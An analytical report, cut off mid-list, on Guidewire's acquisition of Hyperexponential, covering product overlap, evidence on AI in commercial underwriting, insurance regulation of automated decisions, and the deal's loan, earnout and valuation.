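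Analysts had been asking for some time whether AI companies would take business from Guidewire. On the March call, Adam Hotchkiss of Goldman Sachs brought up competition "outside of the core" from newcomers that apply language models to insurers' data and from companies that embed their own engineers with customers. Rishi Jaluria of RBC Capital Markets mentioned the deals OpenAI and Anthropic had announced with leading insurers, but thought they looked complementary to Guidewire's business.

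Rosenbaum agreed with Jaluria and called the AI companies' work "additive". He thought they weren't aiming at the detailed problems of running an insurer's core system, and that their tools would be most useful when connected to one. He told Hotchkiss that claiming Guidewire would own AI in insurance would be a bold statement, and that "what we're going to own in the insurance industry is core systems."

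So Guidewire did not give protection from general AI models as a motive on that call, and its chief executive said more or less the opposite. That motive is still a reasonable inference. Rosenbaum's answer is persuasive for core systems, where the software must calculate an invoice exactly and satisfy regulators, and where insurers hate to change supplier. It's less persuasive for reading a broker's email, summarizing an engineer's report or drafting a reply, which general language models do well. An insurer could use them to build a decent intake tool without Guidewire.

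The danger would be to Guidewire's growth more than to its present income. If the distributor's underwriter spent the whole day in an AI company's application, which read the submission, found the price and sent the finished policy to Guidewire to record, Guidewire would still collect its share of the premium. But it would find it harder to sell that insurer anything new, and the AI company would know much more about how the insurer makes decisions. A general AI model can't easily replace the pricing models that an insurer's own actuaries have built and approved in Hyperexponential's software, so Hyperexponential was a sensible company to buy if Guidewire was worried about this danger.

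Guidewire has been more combative about newer insurance software firms. On the page for its own underwriting product, it dismisses "point solutions" that handle only a fraction of the work. Hyperexponential sells a workbench, and Guidewire's page describes traditional workbenches as often no more than a "single pane of glass" that collects data on one screen and leaves the underwriter to do the rest.

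### What Guidewire already sold

Guidewire launched new products for pricing and underwriting at the Connections conference in October 2025, a year before the deal. PricingCenter is for actuaries and others who set rates, and UnderwritingCenter is for underwriters of commercial insurance. When Guidewire reported its results that December, Rosenbaum pointed to the launches as a sign of momentum.

Guidewire closed its first PricingCenter deal in the quarter to January 2026 and three more in the next quarter, with a Swedish insurer, a Polish insurer and Oklahoma Farm Bureau, the product's first American customer. Rosenbaum said PricingCenter appealed to insurers because it lets actuaries work from the product definitions that insurers have to set up in PolicyCenter, including what each product covers and which facts affect its price. He also warned that insurers study such a purchase thoroughly,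 sometimes with a trial first, and that the business would take a while to build.

UnderwritingCenter was further behind. When Ken Wong of Oppenheimer asked about it in March, Rosenbaum said that Guidewire was still developing it with a small group of customers and that the field was changing very fast. He expected a couple of those customers to start using it in production over the next couple of quarters. Guidewire's undated product page still advertises an early access program for insurers.

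The overlap with Hyperexponential is considerable on paper:

| | Guidewire's own products | Hyperexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Reading submissions | An agent extracts and standardizes the data, then adds online research and outside risk scores | Extraction, validation and outside data |
| Triage | Agents check the insurer's guidelines, the broker's license and sanctions lists | Checks for completeness, appetite and priority |
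| Pricing | PricingCenter, with four deals announced by June 2026 | The company's original and best-established product |
| Link to the policy system | Guidewire built it for PolicyCenter | Connects to the insurer's own policy system |
| Stage | UnderwritingCenter in early access | Pricing in regular use, hyperoperator in a staged rollout |

The two companies offer nearly the same thing for intake and triage, and Guidewire aims UnderwritingCenter at the same buyers, insurers of mid-sized and large businesses and of specialty risks. But the product page shows that what it can do now is more limited. The supported lines include commercial auto, workers' compensation (cover for employees injured at work) and general liability in the excess and surplus market, which takes risks that ordinary American insurers decline. The page doesn't list marine, cyber or fire insurance for the distributor's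 warehouses. The available agents help an underwriter decide quickly whether to pursue a submission, but most of the work on terms and price comes after that.

As pricing tools, the products probably compete less than their descriptions suggest. A farm bureau insurer sells large numbers of fairly similar policies to households and farms and needs to change its standard rates quickly. A specialty insurer pricing a single oil platform needs a model that its underwriter can question and override. There must be a good deal of business between those extremes, such as small shops and offices, that either product could handle.

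Guidewire already had a promising pricing product that suited its existing customers, and an unfinished underwriting product with much the same purpose as Hyperexponential's. The simplest explanation for the deal is that Guidewire decided its own underwriting software would take too long or turn out worse. Hyperexponential has been working on its software since 2017. Rosenbaum's remark about how fast the field was moving supports this explanation, because a supplier that needs two more years to catch up may lose insurers to competitors in the meantime.

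That explanation relies on timing, and Guidewire could have had several reasons for acting in October. But it does at least explain why Guidewire was willing to pay for functions it was already building.

### What ownership adds to a partnership

Hyperexponential was in Guidewire's partner program, and two companies can do much of the technical work as partners. A connector can take the distributor's final terms from the pricing software and create the policy in PolicyCenter, so nobody has to retype the $18,000. Aviva evidently didn't need the two companies to have the same owner before it bought from both.

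Connectors become awkward when something changes. Suppose the actuaries decide to ask every food distributor about insulated wall panels. The pricing model needs a new field. The policy record needs one too, because the insurer will want the answer again when a distributor adds a warehouse mid-year, and a claims handler may want it after a fire. If two companies own the products, each has its own release dates and priorities, and the connector can fall out of date in the meantime. Guidewire makes a version of this argument for UnderwritingCenter, saying that underwriting tools for commercial insurers need to be "aware" of the policy system. One owner can change both products together. Whether it does depends on how well it runs the combined business, and many software companies have bought products without integrating them.

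Selling is probably a bigger difference. Guidewire's salespeople have much more reason to push products that count toward Guidewire's recurring revenue than to push a partner's. They also know when a customer is about to renew a long contract, which is a good time to add a product. As an owner, Guidewire keeps the whole subscription fee, rather than the commission or happier customer it might get as a partner.

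Owning Hyperexponential also prevents a rival from buying it. Another seller of core systems could have bought it, tied it closely to its own product and neglected its connection to Guidewire. Guidewire could have considered this risk without any sign that a rival was interested. An exclusive sales agreement might have secured some of the same commercial benefits for far less money, but it would have been hard to enforce against a new owner, and Hyperexponential had little reason to give up its other sales channels.

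Insurers will still decide which systems may see their claims data after the purchase, and a new parent company won't make underwriters trust an agent any sooner. In March, Rosenbaum said every technology chief he had spoken to at the largest insurers expected to use a mix of suppliers for AI. He thought smaller insurers would take more of it from Guidewire. That fits slightly awkwardly with the purchase, because Hyperexponential's best-known customers include large insurers that can choose among suppliers. They will want the software to work with other companies' systems, so Guidewire could damage the business it is buying if it favors PolicyCenter too strongly.

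On balance, the main reasons for buying are speed and sales. The technical benefits matter less, since a well-funded partnership could have achieved many of them.

### Cyence and ProNavigator

Guidewire had already moved toward underwriting in October 2017, when it agreed to buy Cyence. Cyence used data science to analyze risks that insurers found hard to price, including cyberattacks, reputational damage and new kinds of business interruption. Guidewire (2017) explained that insurers had too few past claims of these kinds to guide underwriting and pricing, and that better data would help them offer more cover. Much of that reasoning would also apply to Hyperexponential, with commercial risks in place of cyber risks.

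Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that advised Cyence, put the price at about $275 million. Guidewire was to pay roughly $140 million in cash, after deducting Cyence's own $10 million in cash, and the rest in about 1.6 million new shares. About 260,000 of those shares were conditional on keeping staff and meeting operating goals. At the implied share price of about $78, they were worth some $20 million, or 7% of the total. For Hyperexponential, the earnout could be 19% of the maximum price. Guidewire has protected itself better this time, although the fixed payment alone is about six times what it paid for all of Cyence.

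Outsiders can't easily tell whether Cyence was worth the money, because Guidewire reports revenue by type, such as subscriptions or services, and not by product. When Rosenbaum reviewed the business in March 2026, he counted 25 deals in the quarter that included data and analytics products, but he didn't mention Cyence by name. That omission is weak evidence, since Cyence's models could be part of what those customers bought. It seems more significant that, eight years after the purchase, Guidewire was launching a new underwriting product and looking for insurers to try it. Cyence may have been a good source of cyber risk data, but it did not make Guidewire a major supplier of underwriting software.

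Hyperexponential's software is harder for an insurer to ignore or remove than Cyence's, because the insurer's actuaries build their models in it and its underwriters use it to work on each case. Cyence supplied one input to an underwriter's decision, for a few kinds of risk, and its analysis was optional.

ProNavigator is a more recent and more encouraging comparison. Guidewire agreed to buy it on October 28, 2025, almost exactly a year before the Hyperexponential deal and also at the Connections conference. ProNavigator's software finds an insurer's own rules and procedures for staff while they work. For example, it could tell a claims handler how the insurer treats food spoiled by a power cut. According to Guidewire (2025), 34 insurance organizations used the software, 12 of them also Guidewire customers. ProNavigator had taken part in Guidewire's program for young insurance technology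 companies, so Guidewire again got to know a firm before buying it.

Guidewire then signed ProNavigator deals quickly, reporting nine in the quarter to January 2026, including Aviva Canada and Gore Mutual, and five in the next. ProNavigator had won 34 customers in all its years as an independent company, compared with these 14 deals in two quarters. Some of the 14 may be existing users who signed bigger contracts, and Guidewire didn't say how much any of them pay. Even so, the numbers support the idea that a small supplier sells more once it belongs to Guidewire.

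Hyperexponential is unlikely to match that pace. An insurer can add a search assistant to its claims screens without changing how it does business, and can drop it if the staff don't like it. To adopt a new pricing system, it has to rebuild its models, run them beside the old ones and persuade its actuaries and underwriters to rely on the result. PricingCenter is a closer comparison, and it had four deals in the same two quarters.

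### Joining the products

Guidewire announced that it would build ProNavigator's search into its own products for underwriters, claims handlers, brokers and service staff. By March 2026, Rosenbaum was describing an assistant that appeared within Guidewire's screens and combined a customer's policy or claim with the insurer's operating procedures. He said Guidewire would later add agents that use ProNavigator to its other applications.

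Guidewire's plan to use Hyperexponential for agentic underwriting is broader. It requires every system to use the same identity for the distributor and each warehouse, from the broker's first email to the last claim. The final terms have to reach PolicyCenter without anyone retyping them, and claims have to flow back to the actuaries. An agent also needs one set of permissions across all of these systems. Otherwise, the pricing software could stop an agent from discounting by more than 10% while the policy system let the same agent issue the policy at any price.

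Guidewire will also have to choose between overlapping products. It could keep UnderwritingCenter for PolicyCenter customers with simpler commercial business and offer Hyperexponential's software to specialty insurers. That would upset the fewest people, but Guidewire would be paying two teams to develop software that reads the same broker emails. Merging the products would be cheaper in the long run but more disruptive for the insurers that helped develop UnderwritingCenter. The overlap is a bigger problem for the agents, because hyperoperator and UnderwritingCenter are both designed to direct a submission from one step to the next, and an insurer will want only one of them to do that.

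## What is known about AI in commercial underwriting

Hyperexponential's customers report saving a lot of time, though much of that came from replacing spreadsheets and had little to do with AI. There is much weaker evidence that AI helps commercial insurers choose and price risks better, and so pay out less of each premium dollar in claims. Guidewire cited both benefits when it announced the deal, but lower loss ratios would be worth far more to insurers than faster work.

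### The finding that Guidewire cited

Guidewire's evidence was a report by Celent, a research and advisory firm that covers technology for financial companies. Celent relayed one outside consulting firm's finding that AI improves efficiency in complex lines of insurance and lowers loss ratios by percentage points.

The consulting firm is probably Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which has published very similar wording. In *How Insurers Can Supercharge Their Strategy with AI*, Freese, Takabe and colleagues (2025) wrote that BCG's work with US and UK commercial insurers "suggests" that efficiency in complex lines can improve by as much as 36%. They also expected loss ratios to improve by up to three percentage points because insurers could use more of the information buried in documents.

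If this is the original source, the loss ratio figure was a forecast. The 36% does come from work with clients, but it is the top of a range. Freese and colleagues don't give the number of insurers, define efficiency or mention a comparison group. They give more detail about customer service, where their figure of over 30% comes from work involving more than 20,000 employees.

Without a definition, "36% more efficient" could mean that AI cuts the time an underwriter spends on each case by 36%, or that the underwriter can handle 36% more cases. In the first reading, the underwriter can handle 56% more cases (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). In the second, the time per case falls by only 26%.

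BCG sells AI projects to insurers, so it has an interest in high estimates. But Freese and colleagues, writing for BCG, acknowledge that many pilots have fallen short and that insurers have struggled to extend AI beyond them.

Celent has commercial ties to this market too. Karlyn Carnahan, who leads its North American insurance work, praised Guidewire's tools for AI agents in the company's August 2026 announcement of Qusar, and presented Celent's research at a joint webinar with Hyperexponential. Analysts often do this, and it doesn't make their research wrong. But if Celent's report only repeated BCG's estimate, it adds little to the evidence for that estimate.

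### What surveys show

Celent's research is more informative about how many insurers use AI. Wilson summarized the webinar for Hyperexponential in *Where AI is actually working in underwriting (and where it's still theatre)*. The share of US P&C insurers with generative AI in production rose from 8% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 44% by early 2025. An insurer could count toward the 44% with a single tool in its claims department. In underwriting, the most common uses in production were analyzing and summarizing documents (29%), analyzing cases (22%) and reading submissions (20%).

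Carnahan placed most insurers between running pilots with unclear returns and using AI in a few defined tasks with measurable productivity gains. Very few had gone further. According to Celent's Raymond, 61% of respondents in the same survey series reported higher productivity or efficiency. However, respondents were judging their own companies' projects, and their answers covered generative AI in general, not just commercial underwriting.

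Celent distinguishes AI that summarizes a file from AI that decides whether to insure the risk, and the two require different evidence. It has described both as slowly making underwriting faster and smarter for small and some midsize businesses. Hyperexponential's best-known customers insure larger and more unusual risks, to which gains on small-business policies may not carry over. InsureTech Connect's *Starting the Countdown to Agentic Insurance*, an event page for a Celent session, reports gains in data entry and document processing from early projects, but says automated decisions "will require years of iteration".

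Trade reporting from this autumn is consistent with that. *Submission intake is insurance transformation's biggest headache* (Davis, 2026) reported that AI was producing benefits first in reading documents, though it still stalled in places. *AI can't fix messy specialty insurance data, says Accelerant exec* (Davis, 2026) reported the view of Aaron DiCaprio, an executive at the specialty insurance company Accelerant, that agentic underwriting depends more on data infrastructure than on the screens people use.

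The 2026 comparison of agentic and simpler systems in straight-through underwriting is closer to a proper test because it gave several systems the same kind of task. It provides evidence about how well the systems handled cases, but an insurer would still need to know whether the policies they approved were profitable.

### What Hyperexponential's customers report

Most of the numbers from actual insurers come from Hyperexponential's marketing. Hyperexponential's *Underwriting Benchmarks* draws on surveys of underwriting teams, without giving the number of people or the questions. Hyperexponential's *Aviva GCS built 20 pricing models in nine months* gives a fuller account of one customer, the part of Aviva that insures large companies and specialty risks. The main results are these:

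| Insurer | Reported result | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Aviva | 20 pricing models built in nine months; a new policy takes under 10 minutes, down from up to an hour | Replaced Excel |
| AEGIS London | 58 pricing models built in nine months | Actuaries rebuilt every model in Python |
| Antares | Changes to a model take under a week, down from two to four weeks | Replaced Excel |
| HDI | Saved the time of two full-time underwriters in UK professional indemnity (liability for professional mistakes) | Automated data capture |
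| Unnamed insurer | Submission to quote takes about 100 minutes, down from 300 | Connected other systems |
| Unnamed insurer | 2,100 hours saved | Ended retyping of data |
| Unnamed insurer | 92 workdays a year saved | Ended retyping into the policy system |

These results are believable. Before the change, Aviva's underwriters waited 20 to 30 minutes to open the spreadsheet and download their data, so almost any modern system would have been an improvement. Aviva was still planning to add machine learning when Hyperexponential published the story, so its results show very little about AI. Most of the other results also come from moving data between systems without retyping it, which conventional software can do.

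The six stories listed in Hyperexponential's *Customer Stories* are dated from January 2023 to July 2024, before the company announced its triage product or hyperoperator.

Some of the percentages are also wrong or misleading. Hyperexponential calls the fall from 300 minutes to about 100 a 77% improvement, but it is 67%. It calls the 92 saved workdays a "38% productivity gain". Ninety-two is 38% of the roughly 240 days a person works in a year, so the company seems to have divided the whole team's saving by one underwriter's year. For a team of ten, the gain would be just under 4%.

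None of the results in the table is a loss ratio. *Underwriting Benchmarks* gives a 2% improvement in the loss ratio as something the company "targets". An older version of Hyperexponential's home page, *Drive performance and profit from your most complex lines of business*, shows "2% pts loss ratio improvement" as a headline figure next to its time savings, with no explanation. These are different amounts. For an insurer with a loss ratio of 60%, an improvement of two percentage points brings it to 58%, but a 2% improvement brings it only to 58.8%. On its current home page, Hyperexponential promises a "better loss ratio" but gives no number.

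Tom Chamberlain of Hyperexponential told a London conference that "ultimately what we're trying to do is influence the loss ratio", and called this a bigger opportunity than cutting expenses, according to InsureTech Connect. He is probably right that it is worth more money, but unfortunately nearly all the evidence from customers concerns time rather than the loss ratio.

### Faster work, more quotes and better risks

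An insurer that saves time doesn't necessarily write more business. HDI could have used the time it saved, equivalent to the work of two underwriters, to answer more brokers, examine difficult risks more carefully or employ fewer people. Only employing fewer people would cut costs right away, and it wouldn't improve the loss ratio, which excludes salaries.

More quotes don't necessarily mean more business either. Suppose ten insurers compete for 100 clients and each quotes for 20 of them. Together they send out 200 quotes and sell 100 policies, so they win half the cases they quote for. If AI lets every insurer quote for 40 clients, they send out 400 quotes but still sell 100 policies, so they win a quarter. The first insurer to speed up may take business from the other nine, but its advantage shrinks as they catch up.

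The extra quotes could even make loss ratios worse. The food distributor now gets four quotes instead of two and will usually take the cheapest, which is more likely to come from an insurer that has underestimated the risk. Insurers can avoid this if AI makes their pricing more accurate as well as faster, but they can't tell from response times whether it has.

A lower loss ratio isn't always a sign of better underwriting. Hyperexponential's *How AI and data technology are transforming the insurance industry* cites a 12.8-point improvement in Allstate's combined ratio (claims and expenses divided by premium) for auto insurance as part of its business case for AI. Allstate mainly insures households, and it had raised its car insurance premiums steeply after heavy losses, which lowers the combined ratio even if the company insures the same drivers. According to the same article, Lloyd's has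 not published a figure for AI's effect on its combined ratio.

Bellizia, Moore and Nelson (2026), in *Softer Rates and Bigger Risks Are Reshaping the US P&C Market*, found that premium rates were softening in several lines, including commercial property, while the cost of losses remained high. An insurer that collects $100 in premium and pays $60 in claims has a loss ratio of 60%. If competition forces it to charge $95 for the same risks, the ratio rises to 63.2%. This 3.2-point increase is slightly more than the whole improvement BCG expected from AI, so an insurer could get the full benefit from its new software and still report a higher loss ratio than the year before.

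### Why the loss ratio takes years to observe

An insurer earns the premium on a one-year policy gradually, so it can't calculate the policy's final loss ratio for at least a year. It usually finds out about a warehouse fire within days, though claims for repairs and lost business may take many months to settle. Liability claims take longer. A visitor who is hurt at the distributor's premises in 2027 might sue in 2029 and settle in 2031. Until then, the insurer relies on its actuaries' estimate of what it will have to pay, which they may revise several times.

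Luck can also hide an improvement in the loss ratio. In the earlier example of 1,000 warehouses, the insurer expects 20 serious losses a year, but chance alone often moves that number by four or five. If each policy sells at the technical price, 20 losses produce $12 million of claims on $19.4 million of premium, a loss ratio of 62%. Four or five losses more or fewer change that ratio by roughly 14 percentage points, so a three-point improvement would not be detectable in one year's results.

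A test could compare warehouses that underwriters priced with AI against similar warehouses priced without it. With the same invented figures, each group would need about 170,000 policies for one year, or 34,000 for five years, for a difference of three points to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a result seriously. Each group's premiums would total more than $3 billion. A real test would need more policies, because this calculation treats all losses as the same size and ignores storms that damage many buildings at once.

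A single specialty insurer would struggle to run such a test, but a group of large ones could do it if they shared data. They would also need a fair way to decide which cases go to the AI, because if underwriters keep the difficult risks for themselves, the AI group will look better even if the AI's judgment is poor. Introducing the software to randomly chosen teams at different times would help prevent this.

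An insurer could avoid the wait for claims with a weaker test. It would give the software submissions from 2018, hide everything that happened afterwards, and check whether the software's prices match the claims better than the underwriters' prices did. The insurer only has claims for policies it sold, so the test can't show whether the AI would have found good risks among the submissions the insurer turned away. A language model's training data might also include reports of a famous fire or a company's collapse, which would give it information the underwriters didn't have.

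Insurers can measure some things sooner than the loss ratio, such as the number of wrong fields in submissions or the share of policies that underwriters sell below the technical price. If AI improves these, the loss ratio should eventually improve too, provided the pricing models are sound. Such improvements are reasonable evidence for an insurer deciding whether to keep using the software, but they don't justify telling investors that the loss ratio has fallen by two or three points.

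### What the $75 billion measures

A small improvement would be very valuable if it were real. Hyperexponential calculates that three percentage points of loss ratio are worth $30 million a year to an insurer with $1 billion in premium. On $75 billion, the commercial premium for which customers use its software each year, a single point would be worth:

1% × $75 billion = $750 million a year

Two points would be worth $1.5 billion and three points $2.25 billion. These figures are this reference's own calculations of the possible benefit, not reported savings. The insurers would get the money, although they might share some of it with reinsurers or have to pass some on to clients through lower premiums. Hyperexponential would get only the fees it could charge the insurers.

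The $75 billion measures how much insurers use the software, not whether it improves their results. Reinsurance News reported that the figure was $45 billion a year earlier, so it grew by two-thirds. New customers probably account for some of that growth, and existing ones may have moved more lines of business onto the software. Either would suggest that insurers like the product, but that is indirect evidence that it improves results, since they may like it because they no longer have to use Excel.

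AI probably affected only a small part of that premium. Wilson reported that the software had automatically read more than 250,000 data points across all customers in the 30 days before the webinar. If a submission has 50 data points, which is a guess, that makes about 5,000 submissions a month. Hyperexponential has claimed more than 40 large customers, so each would be sending about 125 submissions a month through the tool on average, which is modest for insurers of their size. The number has most likely grown since, and one customer was extending the tool to all 20 of its lines of business within three months.

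### Faster answers for brokers

Brokers should notice the change before insurers can measure it in their claims. Hyperexponential promises brokers faster decisions from hyperoperator and says its triage tool lets underwriters give an indicative price within minutes. The distributor's broker could then have several prices by lunchtime instead of spending two weeks chasing underwriters.

Quick refusals are useful too. Brokers often complain more about getting no answer than about being refused, and an early refusal leaves time to try other insurers before the old policy runs out. But a broker who gets an automatic refusal has had no chance to explain, for example, that a warehouse on a flood plain stands on a raised platform. If the insurer gives no reason, the broker can't tell whether it avoids flood plains or misread the address.

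Hyperexponential's triage tool also changes the order of the queue, ranking submissions by how well they fit the insurer's appetite as well as by arrival time. A complete, conventional submission will probably move up, while one for an unusual client may wait longer, even though unusual clients most need a specialist broker. Brokers will learn which submissions rank highly and write theirs accordingly. This is useful if it leads them to include the sprinkler certificate, but not if it leads them to describe a cold store as a warehouse.

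Another risk is that many insurers could refuse the same client if they buy the same flood scores and set similar rules. Underwriters disagree about risks, so a client that one refuses can often get cover from another. Software that applies similar rules to the same data might produce 20 refusals within an hour. Insurers using Hyperexponential write their own rules and build their own pricing models, which should preserve much of the disagreement, but brokers would be wise to watch for matching refusals.

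### Who answers for an automated decision

Hyperexponential advertises its audit trails as "designed for" the PRA, the NAIC, the BMA and Lloyd's. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of British insurers, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) brings together US state regulators, and the Bermuda Monetary Authority (BMA) regulates the island's large reinsurance industry. The company's home page lists them on the same line as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two security standards. Outside auditors check companies against those standards, but "designed for" the PRA doesn't mean that the PRA has approved the software.

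In all the main markets, the insurer is responsible for the policies it issues, even if an AI agent made the underwriting decision, and buying software doesn't remove its duties to regulators. Guidewire would normally be liable to the insurer under their contract, but software contracts usually limit how much the supplier has to pay.

The UK has no general AI law that governs how insurers price commercial risks. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) apply their existing rules on governance, outsourcing and controls. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named executives are personally accountable for parts of the business, so a chief underwriting officer may have to explain what they did to prevent bad automated decisions. The FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires good outcomes for retail customers, can cover small businesses but not the largest commercial risks.

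Insurers in Britain also have a legal reason to be careful with AI summaries. Under the Insurance Act 2015, a business buying insurance must present its risk fairly. If the broker clearly disclosed a disconnected sprinkler and the AI summary left it out, the insurer would probably find it hard to refuse a fire claim by arguing that it hadn't been told.

The EU's AI Act classes the pricing and risk assessment of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. Commercial property and liability insurance are not on the high-risk list, but insurers must still follow the EU's general insurance rules, which make them responsible for work they outsource. In August 2025, the European insurance regulator, EIOPA, published an opinion on how those rules apply to AI outside the high-risk group. It expects insurers to keep records, manage their data properly,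 be able to explain results and have people oversee the systems, in proportion to the risk. Data protection law in the EU and the UK also limits some fully automated decisions about individuals. This might help a baker who trades under their own name, but not the food distributor if it is a company.

American states regulate insurance separately. The NAIC published a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. Regulators in those states expect insurers to keep a written program for governing AI, check the suppliers of their AI tools, and be ready to show how they do both. The bulletin deals mainly with harm to consumers. Colorado has gone further, with detailed rules against unfair discrimination by algorithms, but these cover life, health and private car insurance.

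Older American rules on rates may affect commercial pricing more. States generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and many require insurers to file their rates for ordinary commercial policies. An insurer whose AI agent adjusted a filed rate in a way the filing didn't allow would break the rules, even if the price was accurate. Excess and surplus insurers mostly don't have to file rates, and many states relax the requirement when the customer is a large business. Hyperexponential's software is therefore least restricted in specialty insurance, the business it was built for.

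These rules give commercial clients fairly little protection against a bad automated refusal. Many US states require notice before an insurer cancels or declines to renew a commercial policy, but a new client that an insurer turns away usually has no right to a detailed explanation or a human review. Guidewire's *How AI and Ecosystem Innovation Are Transforming Underwriting* describes underwriters as firmly in control, checking what the AI produces and ensuring it complies with the rules. That description fits an underwriter who opens every file. If software declines or renews policies without review, control depends on who wrote the software's rules and whether anyone checks how they work in practice.

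## The price, the loan and the growth Guidewire expects

Guidewire has to pay $1.7 billion for Hyperexponential years before anyone can measure whether the software lowers insurers' loss ratios. Whether the price is sensible depends mostly on how fast Hyperexponential's recurring revenue grows. Guidewire's forecasts seem to require growth of about 45% in fiscal 2028, including revenue from the two companies' joint sales. Guidewire hasn't published that rate or the price multiples below, but both are calculated from its figures.

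### The payment at closing

The adjustments to the base price depend on Hyperexponential's accounts on the day of closing. If Hyperexponential had $60 million in cash and $10 million in debt (invented figures), a typical contract would have Guidewire pay $50 million on top of the base price. The extra payment would cost Guidewire nothing overall, because it would acquire both the cash and the debt.

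The working capital adjustment protects the buyer if, just before closing, the sellers press customers to pay early and leave suppliers' bills unpaid to raise the cash balance and so the price. Software companies often collect a year's subscription in advance, so a change in when customers pay can shift quite large sums from one period to another. The retention amounts are probably payments to employees who stay, though EconoTimes doesn't explain how they affect the price.

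The lack of closing conditions is more unusual. Most buyers keep the right to walk away if a regulator objects or something goes badly wrong at the target before closing. Guidewire gave up that right, which makes the sale nearly certain for Hyperexponential's shareholders and may have helped Guidewire beat any other bidders. British merger law generally lets companies close without approval, but the competition authority can still investigate afterwards.

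The banks kept more protection than Guidewire did. Their commitment to lend has conditions, but EconoTimes describes these as limited and customary, so there is probably little risk that Guidewire would have to find the whole $1.7 billion elsewhere.

### A loan that falls due in 2029

Guidewire must pay about $700 million from its own cash on top of the $1.0 billion loan, before adjustments and fees. In its June outlook, Guidewire (2026) expected $365 million to $380 million in cash from operations in fiscal 2026, so the payment equals nearly two years of operating cash flow at that rate.

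Bank of America and Citibank are providing a senior secured term loan A. "Secured" means the lenders have a claim on Guidewire's assets if it fails to pay. A term loan A is usually one that banks hold themselves and the borrower repays partly in installments. According to secwatch.observer, the loan matures on December 2, 2029, and Guidewire must repay 5% a year beginning after the fifth full quarter following the closing. If the purchase closes in December 2026, repayments would start around the middle of 2028, at $50 million a year. Guidewire would repay about $75 million before maturity, leaving about $925 million due then.

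Neither EconoTimes nor secwatch.observer gives the interest rate. Each percentage point of interest costs $10 million a year, so a 6% rate, for example, would cost $60 million a year. Loans of this kind usually have floating rates, which would make the cost hard to predict over three years.

Guidewire also has older debt from October 2024, when it issued $690 million of convertible notes that fall due in 2029 (Guidewire, 2024). The interest rate is only 1.25%, or less than $9 million a year, because investors can exchange the notes for shares if the share price rises far enough. If it doesn't, Guidewire has to repay the notes in cash.

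The notes and the balance of the new loan total about $1.6 billion, more than four times the operating cash flow Guidewire expected for fiscal 2026. Guidewire should be able to save a good part of the $1.6 billion by 2029, and banks are usually willing to refinance a profitable company with very loyal customers. But it will have to accept that year's interest rates, and paying the earnout would leave it with less cash.

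### How the earnout divides the risk

Guidewire carries most of the risk because the fixed payment of $1.7 billion is 81% of the maximum price. The sellers keep that money even if Hyperexponential wins no new customers.

The two sides may value the other $400 million differently. Suppose Guidewire thinks Hyperexponential has an even chance of meeting targets that would earn the full amount. Guidewire then expects to pay $200 million of the earnout, or $1.9 billion in all. Sellers who are sure of meeting the targets expect to receive $2.1 billion, though they should value the deal at somewhat less because they have to wait for the earnout. Both sides can therefore sign without agreeing on how fast Hyperexponential will grow.

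Claims Journal wrote of "revenue targets", but they are for recurring revenue, so one-off fees, such as those for building a customer's first pricing models, wouldn't normally count. Neither EconoTimes nor secwatch.observer reports the level of the targets, their dates, or whether Hyperexponential can earn part of the money by partly meeting them.

That last detail could change people's behavior a lot. Suppose Guidewire paid all $400 million if Hyperexponential's ARR reached $150 million by a certain date, and nothing if it fell short. At $149 million, one more medium-sized customer contract would bring the sellers $400 million, so they would have a very strong incentive to get it signed. A sliding scale is safer. For example, Guidewire could pay $8 for every dollar of ARR between $100 million and $150 million. The whole payment would no longer depend on one contract, but a new customer paying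 $1 million a year would still bring the sellers $8 million, regardless of what Guidewire spent to win it.

A sales team with that incentive might offer an insurer months of free model-building, promise features that the engineers haven't planned, or let the customer cancel cheaply soon after the measurement date. Each of these raises ARR in the short term but costs Guidewire money later. A target based on profit would discourage such deals, but it would also let Guidewire shrink the payment by charging more of its own overheads to Hyperexponential. Recurring revenue is probably the better measure for a young software company, since it at least rewards keeping customers as well as signing them.

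Guidewire also has an incentive to reduce the earnout payment. It could delay selling the two companies' products together until the earnout period ends, or credit the revenue to a different product. If an insurer signs one contract for PolicyCenter and Hyperexponential's pricing software at $3 million a year, the $3 million has to be divided between the two products. Under the sliding scale above, moving $500,000 from one product to the other changes the payment to the sellers by $4 million. Carefully written contracts include rules for such cases, but buyers and sellers still go to court over them.

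The earnout is hard to reconcile with Guidewire's reasons for buying the company. Guidewire wants to integrate Hyperexponential's software closely with its own, and perhaps merge it with UnderwritingCenter, its unfinished underwriting product. If customers pay one fee for a merged product, nobody can say exactly how much of that fee Hyperexponential earned. The simplest way to avoid a dispute is to keep the products separate until the earnout ends, but customers may want them combined sooner.

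The earnout also motivates only some of the people who receive it. Venture capital investors will presumably get a large share, but they will have little influence on sales after the deal closes. An engineer with few shares has a lot of influence on whether the products work together but little to gain from the earnout. Payments for staying are a more direct way to keep that engineer.

### What the price buys

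Guidewire expects the purchase to add at least 650 basis points, or 6.5 percentage points, to ARR growth in fiscal 2027. Its starting ARR is $1,237 million at July 2026 exchange rates:

6.5% × $1,237 million = about $80 million

At the previous year's exchange rates, the starting figure is $1,242 million and the result is about $81 million. Hyperexponential should therefore have ARR of at least about $80 million on July 31, 2027. The base price is about 21 times that ARR, and the full price is about 26 times. Both multiples are maximums because Guidewire gave 650 basis points as a minimum, and a higher ARR would lower them.

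The $80 million looks plausible given what else is known about the company. It is about 0.11% of the $75 billion in yearly premiums for which insurers use the software. It is also about $2 million from each of the 40 or so large customers Hyperexponential has claimed, or less if it now has more.

Hyperexponential's ARR was almost certainly below $80 million when it agreed to the sale. If its ARR is growing by 45% a year and will reach $80 million in July 2027, it was about $61 million at the end of October 2026. On that figure, Guidewire is paying 28 times ARR before any earnout.

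Guidewire itself is much cheaper. It had a market value of $12.6 billion on December 3, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Guidewire Software (GWRE) Stock Price, News & Analysis*, and ARR of $1.26 billion at the end of October, which makes a ratio of 10. So Guidewire is paying over twice as much for a dollar of Hyperexponential's recurring revenue as investors pay for a dollar of Guidewire's. But the two ratios aren't like for like, for several reasons:

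- The dates differ. Hyperexponential's ratio of 21 uses a forecast for July 2027. If Guidewire's own ARR grows by 16% in fiscal 2027, its ratio on the same date would be about 9, which makes the gap wider.
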